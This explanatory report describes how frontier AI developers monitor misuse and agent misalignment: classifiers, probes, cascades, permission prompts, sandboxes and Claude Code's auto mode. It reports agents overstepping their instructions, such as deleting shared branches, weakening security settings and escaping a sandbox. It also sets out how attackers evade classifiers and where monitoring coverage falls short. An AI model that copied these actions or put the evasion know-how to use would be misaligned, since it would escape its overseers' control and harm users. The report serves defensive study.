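# How frontier AI developers monitor their deployed and internally used AI agents

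## What is monitored, and the arithmetic of rare events

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They sell access to these models and also use them in their own software work and research. This second use is called internal deployment, and it includes models the company has not yet released. In both settings the models increasingly run as agents, which are language models that work through many steps and act through tools such as a command line, a browser or a code repository. Agents produce far more activity than people could read, so developers run monitors, which are models or programs that read an agent's inputs, reasoning or actions and flag what looks harmful.

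### One task, from prompt to transcript

Suppose an engineer at such a company finds that last night's data-processing job has failed, and asks a coding agent to find the cause and fix it. The request goes to the scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds for programming. The scaffold adds standing instructions and a list of tools to the request, and sends everything to the model. The model first writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, which in this case is that the log should show where the job stopped. Then it writes a tool call, here a command that prints the end of the log. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result to the model, and the loop starts again. The log shows that the job ran out of memory. The agent raises the limit in a configuration file, runs the tests,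 resubmits the job to the company's computing cluster and proposes the change for merging into the shared code. The transcript is the whole record of the prompt, reasoning, tool calls and results.

A monitor can sit at almost any point in this loop. A classifier, which is a model trained or prompted to sort text or actions into categories such as allowed and blocked, can read the engineer's request before the agent starts, or the model's output as it appears. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers computed on the way to each word, instead of the text. A monitor can also stop a command after the model writes the tool call but before it is executed. The scaffold can ask the engineer for permission at that point too, but people tire of being asked. Anthropic (2025) disclosed in its pilot sabotage risk report that most of its internal Claude Code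 users auto-approved code changes and some code execution.

After a run ends, a monitor can read the entire transcript, including the outcome. Reviewers can also look for problems in a proposed code change before it is merged. At Anthropic in the summer of 2025, people reviewed code before it entered the shared codebases, and a Claude model checked some changes for common errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between a change's intended and actual behavior.

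The same step can look different from each of these positions, so one cannot substitute for another. Resubmitting a job looks harmless to a monitor that sees only that command. It is less harmless if the agent switched off a validation check twenty steps earlier to get the job through, but only a monitor that reads back through the run can connect the two.

### Two distinctions

Misuse is a human user trying to do harm with a model, for example a customer asking for help with a biological weapon. Misalignment is a model acting against the intentions of its developer or user without being asked to. The engineer with the failing job intends no harm, so any harm would come from the agent.

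A model can take misaligned actions without having a larger plan. In an April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic reported that its model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had shown rare cases of active obfuscation. It did not think this implied a significantly higher risk of seriously harmful actions. The most serious form of misalignment is what Anthropic calls sabotage, which it defines as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

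A monitor built to catch misuse is poor at detecting sabotage. It looks for dangerous subject matter, which usually shows in the conversation, but the transcript of an agent committing sabotage may be about something as routine as a memory limit. In 2025 Anthropic automatically screened much of its internal traffic for misuse in areas such as bioweapons, and noted that this screening did not target sabotage.

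The other distinction is timing. Blocking monitoring checks an output or action before it takes effect and can stop it. Offline monitoring, which some authors call asynchronous, reviews transcripts after the agent has acted. A blocking monitor has to decide quickly, based only on what has happened so far, and each mistaken block interrupts legitimate work. An offline monitor has more time, but it can only detect problems after the fact. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the testing organisation Apollo Research, quotes Anthropic as reporting that human reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript. That may be soon enough to rerun an experiment that an agent has quietly weakened, but it is too late if the agent has copied a model's weights out of the company.

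In a 2025 list of improvements it might make, Anthropic said that a monitor across most internal use, prompted to look for misaligned behaviour, would likely reduce the risk substantially. If the monitor could also halt the model in rare cases, Anthropic thought the reduction could exceed a factor of ten. These were judgements by the company running the system, not measurements.

The established practice for customer traffic is to block misuse. Anthropic, for example, has used classifiers against biological weapons since May 2025. For misalignment, the better-documented practice is offline monitoring, in which monitors scan transcripts of the developer's own agents and flag suspicious ones for human review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, names Anthropic and OpenAI as the only companies known to have published anything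 about this practice.

Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review also run blocking checks on an agent's own actions. Pistillo and colleagues point out that such monitors generally stop a single action and leave the agent running, and that stricter blocking would plausibly reduce speed. Offline review is also useful against misuse, since a developer that finds abuse in stored conversations can still close the account.

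### Why the developer's own agents matter

An agent that goes wrong at a customer's site can damage that customer's systems. Agents used inside the developer work close to the systems meant to make models safe. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts writing code, running experiments, and training, evaluating and monitoring other models as internal use. An agent with those duties may be able to access its successor's training code, the tests its successor must pass, and the computing clusters that run both.

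Anthropic's 2025 report examined nine pathways through which Claude Opus 4, then a recent model, could misuse such access with catastrophic results. Most begin inside an AI developer. The model could do deliberately poor work on safety research, plant a backdoor in code for a later model to use, or poison the training data of future models. It could also set up a rogue internal deployment, a copy of a model running on the company's computers without authorisation or oversight.

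Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but not negligible, partly because it considered Opus 4 unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. It expected near-future models to need substantially stronger safeguards. Internal use has since grown a great deal. According to Anthropic figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and Claude was writing more than 90% of merged code by November.

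The consequences of internal use can also extend beyond the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to restrict their access to the internet, and compromised the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Lawmakers have begun to address internal use specifically. Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

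### Coverage, recall and false alarms

Coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor reads. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

Coverage matters first because a monitor can't catch anything in traffic that never reaches it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, some contractor traffic bypassed Anthropic's blocking classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026. Coverage can also be partial by design. In 2025, Anthropic's internal monitor ran on 10% of Claude Code's edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, though each check included the earlier actions in the same run. If a monitor reads half of all transcripts and has 90% recall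 on those, it finds 45% of the harmful ones, assuming they are equally common in both halves.

A monitor typically gives each transcript a suspicion score, and the developer chooses the score above which a transcript is flagged. Lowering that threshold flags more harmful transcripts, which raises recall, but also more harmless ones, which raises the false positive rate. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent pursues a harmful side task while a monitor scores it from 0 to 100, Anthropic set the threshold at 30 to keep the false positive rate below 1%.

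One per cent sounds small, but whether it is small enough depends on how rare the harmful cases are. Let b be the share of transcripts that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of N transcripts the monitor correctly flags r·b·N and wrongly flags f·(1 − b)·N. Divide the correct flags by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

In a hypothetical example, a company's agents produce 10 million transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% reads them all. It catches 90 of the harmful transcripts but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100,000. Fewer than one in a thousand flagged transcripts is harmful. If reviewers had time to read only 50 of them and chose those at random, they would have roughly a 4% chance of seeing even one harmful transcript.

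A better recall hardly helps with this. A monitor that caught all 100 would still have a precision of only 0.1%. What matters is the false positive rate, which has to come down to about the same size as b before half the flags are real. With the other invented numbers unchanged:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
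| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 47% |

Anthropic's 2025 tests fall in the second row. At a false positive rate of about 0.1% on internal traffic, its monitor caught 50% of artificial transcripts of subtle attacks and 70% of a simpler set from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. At the invented rate of 100 harmful transcripts in 10 million, the monitor would catch 50 or 70 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, a precision of about 0.5% or 0.7%.

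Developers respond to this arithmetic by monitoring in stages. The first monitor checks a great deal of activity and has a low threshold for flagging, later automated stages discard most of the flags, and people review the rest. Suppose a second monitor, also with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, checks the flags from the invented example. It keeps 81 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms, for a precision of 7.5%. A third such pass leaves about 73 real cases and 10 false alarms, so most of the flags that reach people are real cases.

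But each pass has also discarded real cases, 27 of the original 100 by the end. The calculation also overstates how well the method works, because it assumes that the stages err independently. A harmless transcript that looks odd to one model will often look odd to the next, and a harmful one that looks innocent to one may look innocent to the others. The important figure is therefore the recall of the whole chain. GovAI criticises Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag artificial attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer.

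Real volumes are similar in scale to the invented ones. Pistillo and colleagues combined Anthropic's disclosures from 2026 and report that its offline monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, about 100,000 a week, and that people review about 50 of those flagged. They infer that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If nearly all of that traffic is harmless, the false positive rate is close to the flag rate of 0.1% to 0.2%. Automated steps then select about one flag in 2,000 for a person to read.

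For blocking monitors, the relevant count is often the number of actions rather than transcripts. If a check wrongly stops one harmless action in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless 200-action runs.

Nobody can look up b, which depends partly on what a developer counts as harmful. Anthropic's monitors caught Claude Code weakening minor security settings, for instance by disabling commit signing (a cryptographic signature on code changes) on a user's laptop. If such cases count as harmful, precision goes up with no change to the monitor. If only serious sabotage counts, there are no real cases on which to measure recall, because Anthropic's monitors had found none in real traffic by the summer of 2025. Both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore test with artificial attacks.

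### What was public by the end of 2025

By then Anthropic had published detailed accounts of the classifiers that block misuse. Much less was public about the monitoring of internal agents. The main public description was the pilot sabotage risk report, released on 28 October 2025, in which Anthropic called its automated monitoring of Claude Code pilot-stage. In the accompanying summary, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the report as practice for commitments that did not yet apply. They knew of no other frontier developer that had published a full safety argument of this kind about misalignment.

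## Classifiers that block misuse on customer traffic

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around that training. Developers therefore run separate classifiers on customer traffic, and these can block a reply even when the model complies. Anthropic has described its classifiers in two papers a year apart, and Google DeepMind has published a study of a related method. OpenAI describes its classifiers in system cards, the safety documents it releases with its models.

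Most of this work concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or cyberattacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop "universal jailbreaks", which work on nearly every question in a field and so in effect give the attacker a model without safeguards. They reason that one lucky answer would be of little use to an untrained person trying to make a weapon, who would need detailed answers to many questions in a row and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

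### From written rules to a classifier

The constitution in the paper's title is a plain-English list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, blocked content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while allowed content includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Without entries for allowed content, the classifier blocks too much.

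Anthropic then has models write the training examples. A helpful-only model, which was never trained to refuse, writes questions across all the categories, followed by harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software creates more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones, and another model produces new attacks from descriptions of known ones. Anthropic adds harmless conversations that it collected from contractors rather than from customers. If the rules change, it can generate new examples and train again.

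The 2025 system had two classifiers, each a fine-tuned language model. The input classifier reads the customer's whole prompt. The output classifier reads only the reply. It runs while the model is still writing, because chat products display a reply as it is written. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

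Training such a classifier is awkward, because each example carries a single label for the whole reply and a harmful reply may open with harmless words. Write z_t for the classifier's raw score after t tokens, and σ for the function that turns a score into a probability. The training compares the label with

p_t = (1 − ω)·σ(z_t) + ω·(highest σ(z_s) for any s up to t)

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The maximum matches how the classifier works in use, since nobody can take back a decision to stop a reply. But with the maximum alone only one token per reply contributes to the learning, which makes the early stages unstable, so the training starts from the plain score at each token.

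### What the 2025 tests measured

The best-known results of the 2025 paper come from two systems, and the one that people attacked was a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 participants through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, of whom an estimated 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden CBRN questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer on a checklist of expected details. In an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), none of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail in full, no report succeeded on more than five.

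One report looked like a success at first. The classifier had flagged the replies correctly, but an error in the serving software let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate that Sharma and colleagues call impractical. For a later version, they used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and rules for chemical weapons only. They ran automated tests with 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds that were not in the training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. On a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

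No organised group of people attacked this later version. When the team applied the improved method to the wider CBRN constitution, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, rather than 0.38%. So by early 2025, the Anthropic system that had held up against human attackers was not the one that customers could tolerate.

### Judging the reply together with the prompt

Each of the two classifiers saw only half of a conversation, and further testing revealed attacks that made each half look harmless by itself. Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They worried about this gap because it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduce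 accuracy less.

The remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time as the model writes. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older pair of classifiers over 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. A vulnerability is high-risk if the attack gets more than five of eight target questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the exchange classifier runs a larger model over every reply, so it used 50% more compute than the pair.

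To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. Escalating an exchange does not refuse it, so the cheap classifier can flag far more traffic than customers would put up with as refusals. If the cheap classifier costs c1 per exchange, the expensive one costs c2, and a share e of exchanges goes on to the expensive one, the average cost per exchange is

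c1 + e·c2

In an invented example, the first-stage classifier uses 20 units of compute per exchange, the second-stage classifier uses 100, and 5% of exchanges escalate to the second stage. The average is 20 + 0.05 × 100 = 25 units, a quarter of what running the second-stage classifier on everything would use. The first stage accounts for four-fifths of that average, so halving the escalation rate would save only 2.5 units, whereas a first stage that used 1 unit would cut the average to 6.

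The first stage also used most of the compute in Anthropic's first cascade. Its classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. With the second classifier's compute (c2) set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, matching the share the paper reports.

The next version replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe. The model already computes activations for every token it writes, and a linear probe only multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With c1 close to zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the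 eightfold reduction the paper reports.

A raw probe's score fluctuates from token to token, so one odd token could get a harmless reply blocked. To reduce this risk, training averages the score over 16 tokens at a time, and the deployed version uses a running average. Training also gives the most weight to the places where the score most strongly indicates harm. The probe is therefore not penalized for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful reply as harmless, but it is penalized heavily for a high harm score anywhere in a harmless reply.

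For escalated exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the expensive classifier's. The probe's score is still included because its mistakes differ from those of a separate classifier. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

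| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the final system scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside the live service. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own table lists 0.073% for the older pair, so the new design's main improvement is that it uses much less compute. If the older pair still increased the compute needed to run the model by about a quarter, as in 2025, the new system increases it by less than 1%.

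The evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests. If the final system were no more robust than the older pair, red-teamers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and the bounties also changed between the tests. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the cascade of two classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, with a great deal of effort and automated tools.

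### OpenAI's topic filter and Google's probes

OpenAI has run a two-stage monitor since July 2025, beginning with ChatGPT agent. The monitor first covered biology, and OpenAI later added cybersecurity. A fast classifier first checks whether the content is about the sensitive subject. If it is, a second model places the reply in a written taxonomy of threats, which determines whether the user may see it. The cybersecurity taxonomy in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) ranges from educational material that someone could misuse, through high-risk work with legitimate uses, such as agents searching for vulnerabilities, to harmful actions such as stealing credentials.

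Anthropic's first stage screens for harm, while OpenAI's screens for a topic. A topic is probably easier to recognise than an intention, and harder to disguise. But a topic filter also escalates requests from everyone who works in the field, so e in the cost formula depends on who the customers are. Few customers ask about pathogens, while much ordinary programming involves security, so a topic filter should save less for cyber than for biology.

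The two companies' designs have since become more similar. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), classifiers now monitor the model's activations as it generates a reply, an approach OpenAI first used with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines it.

OpenAI has enforced its cyber rules differently for different customers. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it moved suspicious users to a less capable model. With GPT-5.4, it began blocking individual messages, but only for customers under zero data retention (OpenAI does not store their traffic) who had not joined its programme for vetted security workers. For customers whose traffic it stores, OpenAI relied on monitoring and acted against malicious accounts afterwards. This division makes sense because OpenAI has little to review later when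 it does not store the traffic.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied probes that read only the prompt and look for requests to help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was prompt length, which can reach about a million tokens in Gemini. A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because the harmless text outweighs a few harmful lines. Using the highest-scoring token instead catches these attacks, but in a million harmless tokens at least one will nearly always score high. One such probe wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The design they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

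Google's cascade has two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one and flags those that score above the upper one, and only the uncertain prompts in between go to a Gemini model. Sending about 8% of prompts to the model gave a lower error than using either the probe or the model alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade with a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though they warn that most of the error bars overlap. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

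### The recall that each company reports

Nobody can measure a classifier's recall on real customer traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful requests the classifier missed. Companies publish other metrics instead, but these aren't comparable with one another.

Anthropic mostly reports the share of attacks that succeed. That share was under 5% in the 2025 automated test and about 1.4% with the best probe of 2026, which was tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges. Neither figure is strictly one minus the classifier's recall, because some attacks fail when the model refuses or the attack garbles the answer, which lowers the success rate even if the classifier missed the attack.

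Google comes closest to reporting recall directly. Kramár and colleagues give the share of attacks missed on five test sets, for their selected probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. Turned round, the figures are:

| Test set | Recall, selected probe | Recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests | 91% | 91% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 97% | 94% |
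| Attacks that build up over several turns | 74% | 86% |
| Already known jailbreaks | 98% | 91% |
| Newly written disguised requests | 58% | 79% |

The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 0.3% and 14.1% for Flash. The bottom row of the table matters most for determined attackers, who will write new attacks. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

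OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card does not report recall for the cyber monitor. Its later card for Astra reports a score of 0.998 for responding safely to severe biology prompts, but that score measures the model's own refusals, before any monitor intervenes.

### What happens after the reply

A blocking classifier assesses one exchange at a time, so an attacker can try to avoid it by spreading the work across several. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful operation.

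In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on a hacking group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The operators had split the campaign into small technical jobs, most of which would look like routine security testing on their own. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, and over about ten days it traced and banned the accounts and notified the victims.

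The classifiers in Anthropic's two papers would not have helped, because they look for CBRN material. Cyberattacks are also missing from the four categories of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, the blogger thezvi found it odd that the company still left them out.

When offline misuse monitoring catches such campaigns, it does so by looking at a whole account instead of a single exchange. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier flags 1% of ordinary security requests and 3% of the requests in a disguised campaign. A flag on any one request is nearly useless. But over 1,000 requests, an ordinary account collects about 10 flags and the campaign about 30, a gap that chance alone would almost never produce. If the attacker splits the same 1,000 requests among 20 accounts, each collects one or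 two flags where an ordinary account would have none or one. That difference is too small to reveal the campaign unless the developer can link the accounts.

OpenAI runs a deeper automated analysis on accounts that collect enough flags and, in certain cases where it retains the data, has a person review them. It can respond with a warning, loss of access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, suspension, or a ban. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter setting in which the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally do.

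To keep its classifiers up to date, Anthropic tests them through bug bounties and other red-teaming, fixes the jailbreaks it finds, and searches for universal jailbreaks already in wide circulation. Its report also lists rapid response to new attacks and threat intelligence, the investigation of real attackers that produced the GTG-1002 report. Rapid response can begin only after somebody has noticed an attack, but synthetic training data suits it well because the new attack can serve as the pattern for many further examples.

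### Models and customers without the classifiers

Anthropic runs these real-time classifiers only on Claude models under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was under ASL-3. The most capable model under the lighter ASL-2 protections was Claude Sonnet 4, which was still on sale and widely used. ASL-2 protections consist mainly of training models to refuse harmful requests and providing channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it treats the two models differently because Sonnet 4 is noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry.

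OpenAI similarly applies special safeguards to models that it rates High in a dangerous field under its Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-5.4 mini below High in biology, partly on the evidence of a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology procedures in a laboratory. Among novices with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the main workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it supports leaving small and older models without the heaviest safeguards but is not evidence about the newest ones.

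Anthropic also exempts some users from the classifiers after vetting them manually, probably because refusals are spread very unevenly across traffic. If 0.05% of all exchanges were refused, and all of those refusals fell on the 0.5% of traffic that dealt with sensitive biology, one in ten of those biology exchanges would be refused. Sharma and colleagues found that wrong refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for traffic in general. Google accounted for the same trade-off when choosing its threshold, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question.

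OpenAI's Daybreak Blue exemption gives approved cybersecurity defenders wider access. With it, Astra completes 92% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 2.4% without it. Writing such an exploit is the usual way to confirm that a flaw is real. Before the release, OpenAI said it would open the most advanced cyber work to a group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue later.

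Exempting a customer from a classifier means relying on vetting instead to prevent misuse, and OpenAI counts the takeover of a trusted customer's account among the risks. Some of Anthropic's contractor traffic also went unfiltered for eleven months.

### Permitted tasks

These classifiers sort text by topic, so they are of little use against an agent that misbehaves on a permitted task. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and it deletes a colleague's experiment results. The agent would run the same command if the user had asked for that deletion. The deletion is harmful because the agent lacked permission, which a list of topics such as weapons and malware does not cover.

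An exchange classifier receives the user's request and has learned to use it to work out what the reply is about, but it isn't trained to check whether an action went beyond what the user wanted. A refusal rate of 0.05% therefore doesn't show how often agents overstep their instructions.

The existing filters do not cover misalignment, but Sharma and colleagues suggest that the same method could, with new constitutions. The examples would be the difficult part. A reader can usually tell from a text alone whether it explains how to purify a restricted chemical, but whether a deletion was acceptable depends on who owned the files and what the user had said an hour earlier.

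OpenAI has built a separate system to monitor for misalignment. In March 2026, the GPT-5.4 card described OpenAI's preparedness work on cybersecurity as focused primarily on misuse. By September, OpenAI had added misalignment monitoring to all tool-using work by Astra for outside customers, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". The monitor reads the conversation and the agent's chain of thought and actions for signs that the agent is going outside the user's instructions, for instance by making destructive changes the user did not request. It can pause or end a conversation, but it runs alongside the agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can take effect before the monitor intervenes.

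## Checks that run before an agent acts

Three checks can stop a harmful command from a coding agent before it takes effect: a prompt that asks the user for permission, a sandbox that limits what the command can reach, and a classifier that judges whether the command is harmful. Code that the agent writes for a shared codebase also goes through review before anyone merges it.

### Permission prompts

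When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Users can reduce these prompts by listing commands that the agent may always run. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that most of its own users still auto-approved code changes and simple commands such as running tests. They were prompted to review other commands, but their review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Anthropic thinks this is probably because almost nothing users review is malicious, so they have little reason to be careful.

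Customers behave much the same way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. But many users have also set up Claude Code so that it doesn't ask them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of active command-line users have written their own rules for shell commands, and nearly all of those users have a rule broad enough to allow almost any command.

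Anthropic also directly tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated replacement for the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People stopped just 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943. Simon Willison noted on his blog that auto mode would still have let 11% through.

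The testers had no project of their own at risk, so their 13.6% refusal rate may be lower than that of an engineer working on a production database. But the rate fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and the low stakes do little to explain that decline.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users automatically approve actions about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They follow the overall direction of the work instead of checking each step. This kind of oversight gets harder as agents write longer commands and people run several agents at once.

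### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox makes many permission prompts unnecessary. Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features so that the agent can read files but write only inside its workspace, and by default cannot connect to the network. Within those limits the agent runs largely without asking, which Anthropic found reduced prompts by 84%. OpenAI's Codex follows the same principle. Network access is off by default, and on a user's own machine the agent can typically write only to the current workspace.

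A sandbox applies the same limits whatever the reason for a command, so it can stop a harmful command even when the user asked for it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included sending login credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 reruns. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes would find no mismatch here, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped the transfer.

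Agents often need network access to do useful work, but permission to contact an address allows the use of every service at that address. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has to be able to reach Anthropic's own servers, and an outside report showed that an attacker could use this connection to get files out. Anthropic fixed the flaw by letting through only requests that carry the session's own access token. It noted that the standard isolation software had worked and that the part Anthropic had written itself had failed.

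Anthropic also limits what can leave its own systems. During a security effort that began in April 2026, it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Other controls limit how fast data can leave sensitive environments. Model weights run to several terabytes, so these limits give the security team more time to notice a person or agent copying them.

### How auto mode decides

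In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces the permission prompt. Anthropic released a research preview in March 2026, announced in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and in August began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283. Auto mode is also the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic.

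Auto mode allows many actions without sending them to the classifier. It allows file reads and searches because they change nothing, and edits inside the project directory because the user can review them through version control. Permission rules that the user wrote earlier still apply, except that auto mode suspends any broad enough to allow arbitrary code. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

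For each of these actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls so far. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, because a file or web page may contain planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. When Anthropic put the explanations and tool results back in, the classifier did worse on a test set of dangerous actions. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

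Without tool results, the classifier can't determine where the agent got a detail. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

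The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and it deleted branches on the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. Auto mode would block both actions. Anthropic tuned it for overeager agents and honest mistakes like these, but it would also block the same actions if the agent were following a planted instruction or a goal of its own.

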